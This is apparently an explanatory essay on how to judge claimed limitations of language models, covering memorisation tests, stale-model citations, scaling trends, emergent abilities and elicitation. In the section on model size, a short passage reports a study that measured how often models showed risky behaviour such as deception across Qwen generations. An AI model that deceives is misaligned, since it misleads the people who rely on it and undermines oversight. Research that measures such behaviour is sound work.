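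We can separate memorisation from the other two causes by altering new questions as well as old ones. Suppose a model gets 90% of the old questions right but only 80% of the altered versions. If it gets about 80% of equally hard new questions right, whether or not we alter them in the same way, the extra ten points on the old questions probably came from memory. If its score on the new questions also falls by ten points when we alter them, memory can't be the main cause of the drop, because the model had never seen those questions in any form.

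To test for distraction, a researcher can add a tempting but irrelevant clause to one version of a question and a neutral sentence of the same length to another. If only the tempting clause lowers the score, the added length isn't the cause. The researcher can then tell the model that some of the information may be irrelevant, as Ivanova and colleagues suggest, and see whether it can ignore the clause.

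Fragile reasoning should show up as a pattern across repeated runs. A model that makes random slips will sometimes fail any version of a question. If a model solves one version nearly every time and nearly always fails another that uses a different name, the wording must be affecting how it works out the answer.

Few GSM-Symbolic results allow such a clear diagnosis. Długosz and colleagues attribute the drops in two models, Gemma2-9B and Mathstral, to patterns learned in training, because the drops appeared only with the standard prompt and larger numbers didn't explain them. But they admit that sensitivity to prompt format could produce the same results in the models whose drops vanished with every other prompt.

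Even clear evidence of memorisation would not show that a model cannot reason. Students who have seen an exam in advance do better on it than on a new one, and their score on the new exam is the better measure of what they can do. In the rerun, Mathstral correctly answered 82.0% of the original questions and 75.1% of the altered ones. Even if memorisation explained the whole difference, the model could still solve about three-quarters of the altered questions without having memorised those versions.

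## What does a result from a superseded model say about current models?

Even when a fair test reveals a real failure, the result applies only to the models tested. By the time a study is published or cited, more capable models have often superseded them. The result may still be true of the older models, but readers can easily mistake it for a fact about today's best ones.

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2022) uses "underclaiming" to describe research writing that implies the best current systems are much less capable than they are. His examples come from natural language processing.

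### A reading test from 2017

In 2017, Jia and Liang tested systems that answer questions about a passage. They used a simple program to add text to the passages, which fooled many of the best systems of the time but not people. Zhou and colleagues later ran the same test on newer systems. Bowman collected the scores below, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely a system's answers match the correct ones.

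| System | Year | Ordinary passages | Passages with misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 |

In two years, the gap to a perfect score on the altered passages shrank by about half, from 61 points to 31. BERT and XLNet were also a different kind of system, because they had first learned from a large body of general text, a stage called pretraining, while the 2017 systems learned the task from scratch.

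Yet papers kept citing the 2017 result without identifying the systems tested. In 2020, for example, Linzen used it to support the claim that "current deep learning systems" behave unpredictably on cases unlike their training data. Bowman objects that nobody had reason to think the failures reported in 2017 resembled those of current systems.

XLNet still lost 20 points when the passages contained misleading text, so the later scores don't refute Linzen's claim. But we know about that loss only because someone ran the test again. Nobody could have predicted from the 2017 experiment whether a 2019 system would lose 40 points, 20 or none.

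### Why studies of weaknesses arrive late

Developers usually announce a model with a list of its successes, and other researchers publish studies of its weaknesses later. Bowman sampled ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of NAACL 2021, a large conference in the field. Five studied only BERT, which came out in autumn 2018, and none studied a model released after summer 2019. The median lag between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years at NAACL and two years at EMNLP, another conference held later in 2021.

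Ten papers are a small sample, but Bowman's main worry doesn't depend on the exact lag. Anyone who reviews the research on a problem will find successes of the newest systems alongside failures of older ones. If they don't notice that the results come from different generations of models, they may conclude that the successes aren't real.

Results can differ greatly between model generations. On a common-sense test that requires working out what a pronoun refers to, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa got 96% right. The two models are so similar in design that researchers could have run most of their BERT experiments on DeBERTa unchanged.

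### Is resistance to hype the cause?

Bowman attributes much underclaiming to well-meant resistance to hype, but thinks underclaiming can backfire. A company that sees a system working well has little reason to believe researchers who say the system understands nothing, and may then ignore them when they correctly warn that it is biased. Underclaiming also makes it harder to prepare for the effects of more capable systems.

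Academics understate what existing methods can do even in fields with little hype to resist. They have an incentive to do so, because a new method looks better if the old ones look bad. They also tend to repeat their field's standard citations without checking whether the results still hold.

One of Bowman's examples fits this explanation at least as well as it fits his. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021) cited an argument that a model cannot learn meaning from text alone. They used it to motivate a new technique for training language models, still on text alone. The citation gave their technique a problem to solve, and it's hard to see how it would have made people less enthusiastic about language models.

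Urging authors to stop overcorrecting for hype won't help much with careless citation, but a reporting rule can work whatever their motive. Bowman proposes that anyone who describes a model's failure should make clear what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best current ones, and whether someone designed the test to make that model or a similar one fail.

He deliberately doesn't ask the same of papers that report successes. Developers try to make each new model do what the last one could and succeed where it failed, so an old success is more likely than an old failure to hold for the next generation. But a new model can be worse at some tasks than the one it replaces.

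### An audit of 18,574 papers

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, looked for the same problem in a much larger body of research. They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic work, and found 112,303 candidate papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. They then used a DeepSeek language model to screen the titles and abstracts, and selected 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. The main fields were medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

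To measure how far behind the tested models were, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks (standard tests). Not every model has been tested on every benchmark, so a plain average would favour models tested on the easy ones. Epoch instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the difficulty of all the benchmarks and the ability of all the models together, choosing the values that best explain the scores, so a good score on a hard benchmark counts for more than the same score on an easy one.

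Epoch's scale is arbitrary, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9.

For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor calculated

gap = score of the best model publicly available on the test date − score of the best model in the paper

For example, a 2023 paper that tested only GPT-3.5 Turbo while GPT-4 was the best model available has a gap of 12.63 points.

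The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026, so the median gap corresponds to roughly ten months of progress. About 17% of the papers had no gap because they tested the best model available.

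The gap grew by an average of 4.07 points a year, but not steadily. The median gap was 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 for those from 2024 and 14.01 for those from 2025 and early 2026. It probably dipped because many researchers had switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 by 2024, when the best models were not yet far ahead of GPT-4. Many then kept using GPT-4, which remained the most common choice until autumn 2025.

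### How certain is the size of the gap?

The median depends heavily on two assumptions. Most papers don't give the test date, and many identify the model only as "ChatGPT", a product that has run on many models.

| Assumption | Median gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis: test took place 180 days before publication unless the paper gives a date | 10.45 |
| Test took place on the day of publication | 14.84 |
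| Test took place a year before publication | 3.83 |
| Only papers that state a test date | 3.52 |
| "ChatGPT" means the best OpenAI model it offered at the time | 2.21 |
| Leave out papers that mention "ChatGPT" without a version | 7.49 |

Among the 746 papers with a stated date, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months of progress. The gap may be smaller because authors who report dates choose more carefully which model to test. But the figure is close to the one for tests a year before publication, so the 180-day assumption may also be too short. If so, researchers tested better models for their time than the main figure suggests, and those models fell behind newer ones during writing and peer review.

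That would be fairer to the authors, but it makes little difference to readers, who see the paper only after it is published. The most relevant figure for them is 14.84 points, roughly how far the tested model is behind the best one on the day of publication.

The main analysis treats "ChatGPT" with no version given as GPT-3.5 Turbo. To check this assumption, Gringras and Salahshoor looked at 189 papers whose full text names the model. The assumption made the gap too large in 119 of them and gave the correct gap in the other 70. Assuming the best model that ChatGPT offered would make the gap too small, because many researchers used an older or free version. Of 75 tests run after GPT-4o came out, 46 used an older model.

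We learn very little from the median gap being above zero. A paper can test the best available model but can hardly test a better one, so almost any lag in the literature would produce a positive median. Gringras and Salahshoor themselves call the test against a gap of zero nearly tautological.

A separate analysis in the audit included only papers that had tested a model when a better one from the same family was available, so the gap was bound to be positive. The two models also had to have been released within 90 days of each other. The median gap was 12.63 points. Of the 4,014 papers, 2,588 involve the same pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which the audit's dates place exactly 90 days apart. Moving GPT-4's release date by one day, to the date OpenAI gives, lowers the median to 8.54 points.

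The audit is therefore good evidence that researchers often test models well behind the best available, but the typical gap could be anywhere from a few months of progress to more than a year.

### Claims about "AI" in general

A result from an old model misleads readers less if the abstract names the model. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about "AI" or language models in general. They used a language model to code the abstracts. It missed some of these conclusions, so they corrected the estimate using 231 papers that two people had also coded. The odds that an abstract draws such a conclusion rose by about 23% with each publication year.

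Some class-level claims are well supported, but the audit counts a general conclusion from tests of many leading models the same way as one from a single weak model. In the fields where Gringras and Salahshoor expected a comparison with people, 8.9% of papers combined four problems: a gap of at least 12 points, weak or unreported settings, a class-level claim and no human comparison. The share rises to 36.8% if either a class-level claim or a missing human comparison is enough.

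Readers often can't tell how researchers ran the model, either. Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 2.2% of abstracts mention whether it was on. Abstracts are short, but even in full texts the figure is only 21.2%. High reasoning effort removed nearly all of GPT-5.4's errors in the ordering experiment, so a result can be almost impossible to interpret if the setting isn't reported.

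Other audits have found similar omissions. Gringras and Salahshoor cite Ko and colleagues (2025), who checked 159 medical papers in leading journals. Nearly all of the papers (96.9%) reported the model version, but only about half reported the test date or the exact prompt, and 6.3% reported whether the model could search the web. Bin Tareaf and colleagues (2026) examined 11,628 records of medical research. They measured the time from the release of each study's newest model to the study's publication, and found that this lag is growing too. Their measure does not depend on a capability index or a guess about the test date.

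### Do negative findings come from older models?

If weak models were the main reason for negative findings, papers that report failures should have larger gaps than papers that report successes. Gringras and Salahshoor found no statistically significant difference. They estimated that the gap was 0.29 points smaller in papers that report failures, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 points smaller to 0.20 points larger. Unless they badly misclassified papers as positive or negative, any overall difference is small.

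So the audit doesn't support the suspicion that researchers pick old models to make AI look bad. But if Bowman is right that successes carry over to newer models better than failures do, the same lag is more of a problem for negative findings. A current model can probably do what an older one did, but we can't assume it still fails where the older one failed.

The audit also doesn't show that any particular finding is wrong, because Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the studies. A paper could test a model 15 points behind the best and still reach a conclusion that is true of the best model.

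### A checklist for authors

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. Researchers who follow it identify the model, explain why they chose it and what they compared it with, describe its settings, and check that their conclusion matches the evidence. The settings include reasoning mode and effort, tools, any harness, prompt style and the number of runs.

They suggest that journals reject a paper without review if it leaves out the exact model version, the kind of system the conclusion is about, or whether reasoning was on. Authors could cover all three in two sentences, for example: "We tested GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning switched off. Our conclusions concern small, inexpensive models and not the best ones available."

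The date of the test isn't one of the three essential items, although a separate specification for the same checklist makes a missing date grounds for rejection, an acknowledged inconsistency. The date should be essential, because readers need it to work out which better models the researchers could have used. Requiring it would also improve current practice more than requiring the model version, at least in leading medical journals, where nearly all papers already give the version.

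A checklist can show readers which model a study tested, but it can't make researchers test a better one. This information helps only if the people who cite the study pass it on.

### Good reasons to test an older model

Bowman accepts that long delays can be justified. Careful analysis takes time, and researchers who want to explain a known effect need a model where they can reproduce it.

Many older models also have open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that training produced. Researchers can examine the model's internal workings or read its token probabilities, as Hu and Frank did in their grammar experiment. They can also rerun a study years later on exactly the same model, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. Długosz and colleagues could recheck so many of the GSM-Symbolic results because they worked with open models.

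Academics without enough funding may also have to use older models that are free to access. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that testing the best models is expensive and that a research grant may not cover it. They think funders should pay for access to newer models.

Sometimes the older model is the right one to study. If a hospital uses a small, cheap model, its doctors need to know how that model performs, regardless of what the best model can do.

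These are good reasons to test an old model, but none of them justifies a conclusion about "AI" in general. If a researcher can afford it, the simplest improvement is to run the finished experiment on one recent model as well. As Bowman says, adding a newer model to even a few of the BERT studies would have taught us much more about the technology of the time.

### A 65% drop in a policy report

Summaries for policymakers can omit a study's details. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes recent progress in AI for readers including governments. One paragraph of the October 2025 update discusses whether recent gains reflect "genuine reasoning".

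They cite the Apple puzzle study as finding that reasoning models cannot solve problems above a certain complexity, even with adequate computing resources. They don't say that the finding came mainly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, or mention the objection that some of the puzzles had no solution. When they cited it, the study was four months old, but OpenAI had already released GPT-5.

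The next sentence contains a more serious mistake. It cites GSM-Symbolic for the claim that reasoning models' performance can drop "by as much as 65% when benchmark questions are rephrased". That drop was measured on Phi-3-mini, a small model that is not a reasoning model, and it came from adding irrelevant clauses to the questions, not just rephrasing them.

Irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy far less for the two reasoning models in GSM-Symbolic, by 19 points for o1-preview and 27 for o1-mini. New names and numbers, which are closer to rephrasing, lowered neither model's accuracy by more than about three points.

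Bengio and colleagues are cautious about what the results mean. They present the question as a debate, say only that the models "may" rely on pattern-matching, and leave open whether new methods will fix the flaws. But their mistake is about which model produced the results, so a policymaker could still conclude that the leading models of 2025 might lose most of their ability when someone rewords a question. Bowman's rule would probably have prevented this by requiring them to check what kind of model had failed.

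One example can't show how often this happens. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't trace how later documents cited the papers in their audit, so the effect of class-level claims on policy is still mostly a guess.

### When to run the test again

An old negative result shows that specific models failed a specific test when it was run. It also suggests where newer models might be weak, but a reader needs evidence connecting the old models to the new ones before concluding that the new ones fail too.

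General progress is a poor guide to whether a specific weakness remains. Between ReasoNet and XLNet, scores rose by eight points on ordinary passages but by 30 on misleading ones. But a weakness can also persist in a newer model. In Igbinedion and colleagues' tests of Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 8% of the puzzles and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 16%.

It is easier to judge whether a failure applies to current models if its cause is known. If a model failed because its answer didn't fit within an output limit, a reader can look up the limit of a newer model. If the cause is unknown and nobody has published results for current models, someone has to rerun the test to find out whether they still fail. Rerunning it is most important when the new models differ in kind from the old ones, as pretrained systems did from those of 2017 and as reasoning models do from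 GPT-4.

A rerun is much more informative if it includes the old model. Suppose a current model passes a test that an older one failed three years ago. If the older model now passes too, something in the set-up must have changed, and the current model's pass is weak evidence of progress.

The original questions may also have entered the newer model's training data since they were published. New questions of the same kind avoid this problem but might be easier, so it helps to test the old model on them too. If the old model still fails and the current model passes, the improvement is probably real. The LessWrong rerun of GSM-Symbolic's irrelevant clauses allowed this check because it included the original GPT-4o.

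Nobody can run this check after a company withdraws the old model, so it's worth including at least one open-weight model in the original study.

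## What does the trend across model sizes say about a limitation?

Rerunning an old test on a newer model shows whether a failure remains, but researchers need to test models of several sizes to see whether it shrinks as models get larger. Suppose a small model gets 40% of some logic problems wrong. If larger models of the same design get 25% and then 16% wrong, the small model's failure is weak evidence of a fundamental limit. If they all get about 40% wrong, or the largest does worst, the case for a limit is stronger.

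But the direction of a trend depends on what "larger" means and on how researchers measure the failure.

### Three kinds of scale

Scaling up a model can mean giving it more parameters, using more computation to train it, or letting it write more tokens before it answers. Parameters and training computation often rise together, but not always. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists two DeepMind models, Gopher with 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla with 70 billion, that took almost the same computation to train because Chinchilla learned from more text. If Chinchilla fails less often than Gopher, a plot of failures against parameters makes the failure seem to grow with scale, while a plot against training computation shows two models of almost the same scale with different results.

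Thinking time can matter more than either. *SLR* (2025), which tests whether models can work out logical rules, found that ordinary models improved only slightly as they grew, and that even the largest did worse than reasoning models. Someone who had plotted accuracy against parameters alone would have seen a nearly flat line and might have taken it for a limit of language models in general. (Reasoning models also differ in their training, so the extra tokens may not deserve all the credit.)

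### When the gap closes because scores approach 100%

Suppose three models of increasing size answer a set of original questions and a set of altered ones, as in GSM-Symbolic.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 2.25 |
| Medium | 80% | 66% | 14 points | 2.06 |
| Large | 95% | 91% | 4 points | 1.88 |

The accuracy gap shrinks by four-fifths but the odds ratio barely changes, so the gap alone makes the larger models look as if they have almost overcome the problem. The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. The small model's odds are 60/40 = 1.5 on the original questions and 40/60 = 0.67 on the altered ones, which gives an odds ratio of 2.25.

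If the alteration had divided every model's odds of a correct answer by 2.25, the gap would still have fallen from 20 points to 16 and then to 5.6, because the same change in odds removes fewer points from a model that gets 95% right. This ceiling effect therefore accounts for 14.4 of the 16 points by which the gap narrowed.

The right measure depends on the claim. Someone who uses the large model mainly cares that rewording a question lowers the score by four points. Someone who claims that larger models' reasoning is less fragile needs a measure that allows for the ceiling on scores. The odds ratio does this if an alteration makes questions harder by the same amount for every model, which may not be true. The ratio of error rates gives the opposite trend, because the small model makes 1.5 times as many errors on altered questions as on the originals, and the large one makes 1.8 times as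 many. A researcher who picks the measure after seeing the scores can therefore choose which trend to report.

The gap between models' results on two kinds of prompt can also widen with size while both results improve. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of Codex, a language model with extra training on computer code. When the prompt contained subtle bugs, larger versions of Codex wrote more correct code than smaller ones, but the gap between their results with and without bugs was larger. Whether larger models handled bugs better therefore depends on whether the measure is their results on buggy prompts or the drop that bugs caused.

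A test can't show whether model size helps if nearly every model already scores near the maximum. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), for example, most of the 16 open models tested stayed at or near 100% on chains of up to 64 logical steps.

Sometimes a measure changes with model size for reasons that have little to do with reasoning. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) measured how often models contradict themselves by accepting both a statement and its negation. Llama models with 8 billion parameters did so less often than those with 1 billion, but their accuracy was almost the same (1.4 points lower). Contradictions fell mostly because the larger models committed to either statement less often, which left fewer cases where they could accept both.

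The answer format can distort a trend too. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) found that, on the hardest level of a mathematics test, a scoring program couldn't read 20.2% of the outputs from a model with half a billion parameters and 13.3% of those from one with 3 billion. Some of the larger model's advantage in accuracy could therefore come from finishing its answers properly more often. Extra demands like this tend to hurt small models most, so a test that includes them can make an ability seem to grow faster with model size than it does.

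### Tasks on which larger models did worse

McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. They received 99 submissions and gave 11 of them third prizes. No task met the criteria for the two higher prizes, often because the entrants hadn't shown that the failure had serious real-world consequences. People agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time on every winning task.

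| Task | Question, shortened | Right answer | Tempting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | End "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy" | heavy | fonder |
| Redefine | π now means 462. What is its first digit? | 4 | 3 |
| NeQA | A beagle is *not* a type of what? | pigeon | dog |
| Modus Tollens | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. So he has no pet. Is that correct? | Yes | No |

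Because entrants had looked for tasks on which larger GPT-3 models did worse, McKenzie and colleagues also ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. Most of the declines appeared in those models too, so they weren't specific to GPT-3. The contest can't show how common such tasks are, since it collected only examples of them.

A larger model can score lower than a smaller one without having lost an ability. On NeQA, small models guessed and scored about 50%. Larger models scored below 50%, apparently because they had learned the relevant facts, such as that a beagle is a dog, but ignored the "not" in the question, so neither group could do the task. On Modus Tollens, the right answer was always "Yes", and most models scored close to either 100% or 0%. A small model that always answers "Yes" gets full marks without using any logic, so the steep fall in scores may reflect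 a change in which word the models gave most often.

Wei and colleagues then tested Google's PaLM, whose largest version had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Scores still declined steadily with size on only four of the 11 tasks. On six they followed a U-shape, falling and then rising again, and on one they improved throughout.

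Wei and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain an easier task that distracts from the real one. Small models can do neither, medium-sized models do the easy task and get the answer wrong, and large models can ignore the easy task. This explanation fits NeQA well, but they didn't test it.

"U-shaped" can also overstate the recovery. Going by McKenzie and colleagues' descriptions, the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest on four of the six tasks: Memo Trap, NeQA, Modus Tollens and Resisting Correction (which requires copying a sentence with its mistakes). On Memo Trap and NeQA, performance rose only slightly at the largest size. Wei and colleagues themselves warn that the tasks are not solved.

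A decline in performance as models get larger is poor evidence of a fundamental limit if one example in the prompt can reverse it. The prompt changed the trends as much as size did. None of the four remaining declines continued to the largest model when the prompt included one worked example. PaLM models of every size got almost all of the Modus Tollens questions right when that example included a chain of thought.

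GPT-4, released after the contest, scored nearly 100% on Modus Tollens but did worse than every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave nine of the tasks to the reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3. All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and more thinking mostly left scores unchanged or raised them. Memo Trap was again an exception, where Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended thinking than without it.

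Extrapolating from the 2022 models would therefore have been wrong for Modus Tollens and, at least up to GPT-4, right for Memo Trap. Nobody could have told from the curves alone which trend would continue.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Some trends stay flat across a range of model sizes and then jump. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported a large jump in arithmetic between its second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, and its largest, with 175 billion. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. If such jumps are common, a flat line is much weaker evidence of a limit, because performance might jump at the next model size.

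Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule produces many of these jumps. Their reasoning uses the same formula as the argument about rare slips on long puzzles, but here the answer length stays fixed while the chance of getting each token right rises with model size. The table shows four imaginary models writing five-digit answers, with one token per digit.

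| Digits correct | Fully correct answers | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3.1% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 16.8% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59.0% | 0.5 |

The models improve in equal steps, but the values in the middle column stay near zero and then rise sharply. On a test of 100 questions, the weakest model would probably score zero, as if it had no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the changes needed to correct each answer instead of requiring a perfect one, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. When they still required perfect answers but used many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that two all-or-nothing measures accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection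 of tests.

Scores of zero at every model size are the least informative kind of flat trend, because the scoring rule may not register partial progress. Researchers should look for such progress before treating the zeros as a limit.

Jason Wei, who led the paper that defined emergent abilities, objected in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that we often want a perfect answer. If someone asks for 15 + 23, 37 is close but no use. Partial credit can also be arbitrary. If we count wrong digits, 4,238 and 9,237 are equally good answers when the correct sum is 4,237. His stronger point is that a smooth measure is useful for forecasting only if it predicts when the strict score will rise, and he had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

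Other replies report jumps that remain when the measure is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' scores on two broad knowledge tests during training. Even with measures that give partial credit, scores began to improve only once the models' error at predicting text had fallen below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points to tasks such as modular arithmetic where the improvement still looks discontinuous. It also criticises a formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps. A series of scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below the formula's threshold, although most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

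The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that some reported emergent abilities are artefacts of the analysis, but they explicitly don't claim that emergent abilities are impossible. Their evidence is strongest for arithmetic with multi-digit answers and doesn't necessarily apply to other tasks.

Luck in training also complicates the trend. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in their random seed. On additions longer than those in training, the models' scores fell into two clusters, one higher than the other, even under a continuous measure. If large models behave the same way, a jump between two sizes could partly reflect which cluster each model fell into by chance. Developers usually release only one model of each size, so outsiders can't check this.

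### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

Gema and colleagues looked for tasks where more thinking time makes models do worse. In one, they mentioned an apple and an orange, added irrelevant mathematical statements, and asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 got almost every question right with little or no thinking and about 85–90% right with long thinking. Its chains of thought often included the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant numbers.

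The team varied thinking time in two ways. In one experiment, they asked for different amounts of thinking. In the other, they had each model answer every question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. In the second experiment, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell the most, from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest, when the prompt contained five distracting statements.

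That second comparison can't show that length caused the errors, because a model that goes wrong early may write more as a result. When the team requested longer thinking from DeepSeek-R1, the large drop did not appear, which makes this explanation more likely. Claude Opus 4's decline is better evidence that longer thinking causes errors, because it appeared in both experiments and remained when the team told the model that it didn't have to use all the thinking it was allowed.

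Even when longer thinking does cause a decline, the decline may be specific to a task or a training method. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard school arithmetic, including a version with easier distractions. When models predicted students' grades from their habits, several did worse with more thinking because they gave too much weight to sleep and stress. Giving the models a few examples with real grades largely fixed this.

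*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that longer thinking doesn't reliably help with questions that depend on knowing facts. This is less surprising, since thinking can't supply a fact the model never learned. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), models that answer questions about sound got worse with longer thinking until the researchers changed the training to reward good reasoning steps as well as right answers. Accuracy then rose with length up to a point, so the original decline came from how those models had learned to think.

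### Is it size or something else?

Larger models are often newer, and newer models usually have better data and training methods. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) measured how often models showed risky behaviour such as deception, which isn't a reasoning failure but can be compared across model sizes in the same way. The rate was 41 points lower in a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters than in a Qwen3 model with 235 billion. But it was also 37 points lower in a Qwen3.5 model with only 35 billion parameters, and the four-point difference between the two Qwen3.5 models could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). Anyone who compared only the two largest models would have attributed the drop to size, when it came almost entirely from the new generation.

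Using models with the same family name doesn't fully solve this. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, notes that such models can still differ in training data and other components. It examined 375 comparisons in which a smaller model had outperformed a larger one. With a chain of thought, the smaller model's typical lead disappeared, although it kept a clear lead in 96 cases. Part of the change may be luck, because failures selected for retesting tend to look better the second time, whatever the prompt.

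The same kind of selection inflates the main result in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026). The paper identifies 115 problems on which larger models do worse and reports that small models got 66.1% of them right and large models 41.5%. The gap had to be large because the problems were chosen for showing this pattern.

Comparing models within only one family creates the opposite problem. *CritICL* (2026) suggests that failures may persist across a family's sizes because the models share a design, training data and tokeniser. If performance doesn't improve with size in one family, the cause could therefore be how that developer builds its models. Researchers need to find the same trend in several families to support a claim about language models as a class.

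### How to report a trend

*ARBOR* (2026) is a good example to follow. It compares Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters on the same questions and counts several kinds of faulty reasoning step. For each kind, it reports how fast the error rate changes with model size as an elasticity, with a 95% confidence interval. The elasticity is the logarithm of the ratio of two models' error rates divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their sizes. An elasticity of −0.5 means that a model four times as large makes half as many errors per step.

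Most kinds of needless repetition and some unsupported deductions became rarer as model size increased, but other faults, including those most closely associated with wrong answers, did not. A single accuracy score would not have separated these two groups of faults. Most of the improvement came between the two smaller models, and only one kind of fault kept becoming rarer up to 32 billion parameters, so a single slope for the whole range can hide a levelling off.

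The interval matters because trends are noisier than single scores. In the ceiling example, an odds ratio that falls from 2.25 to 1.88 suggests that the alteration affects the large model slightly less. With 100 questions of each kind, that difference would be far too small to distinguish from chance. Detecting it would take about 5,000 of each, or somewhat fewer if the researchers paired each altered question with its original.

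Finally, a forecast should state which model sizes it is based on and how far beyond them it extends. Suppose three models, each ten times the size of the last, have error rates of about 40%, 25% and 17%. Two simple curves fit these results. In one, each tenfold increase in size removes three-eighths of the errors, while in the other it halves the gap between the error rate and a floor of 10%.

| Size relative to the smallest model | Error rate with no floor | Error rate with a 10% floor |
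|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 25% | 25% |
| 100 | 15.6% | 17.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| 100,000 | 3.8% | 10.9% |

With 300 questions, the standard error at the third size is about two points, which is too large to distinguish between the curves. A reasonable forecast for a model 1,000 times the size of the smallest would be roughly 10–14%, and any forecast beyond that would be close to a guess.

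An error rate that falls with model size therefore may never reach zero. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) goes further and argues that some errors will remain in any model, however large. Its proof shows that every model fails on at least one input, but the error rate could still be too low for any user to notice. To show that the remaining errors matter in practice, researchers have to estimate how frequent they are.

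Even without a floor, progress may be too slow to help. On the first curve, getting from 40% to below 1% would take about eight tenfold increases in size. A developer could reasonably call that a limit of building larger models, but it wouldn't limit what better data, new training methods or longer thinking could achieve.

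## How much help should a model get before a failure counts as an inability?

A model that fails a test may pass it at the same size if given more help, such as a clearer prompt, worked examples, more thinking time, tools or further training. Researchers call this elicitation because the aim is to bring out what the model can already do.

If a system solves a problem even once, and neither luck nor a leaked answer explains it, then that system can solve the problem. A failure shows only that the system did not solve it in this set-up, and someone can always suggest another prompt. But the system includes any help the model was given, and with enough help almost any system will pass.

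### A game without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds AI tests, released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what these actions do or how to win. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games test how well a player explores, works out the rules, finds a goal and plans.

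Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. So when the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it isn't describing a typical person.

A model earns credit for each level it finishes, depending on how many moves it needs:

level score = (moves in the human baseline ÷ moves the model took)²

A model that takes 20 moves where the baseline is 10 gets 25%. Later levels count for more. To limit costs, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many moves as the median human on a level.

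The best model at the release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model would also score roughly 0.5% if it solved a fifth of the levels, by finishing only the first of five in every game, and took about 3.7 times as many moves as the baseline. A model that needed six times the median number of moves would get nothing, even if it would eventually have won. The score therefore measures how efficiently a model learns a game, and is weaker evidence of whether it could learn the game at all.

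### Help that reveals an ability and help that supplies it

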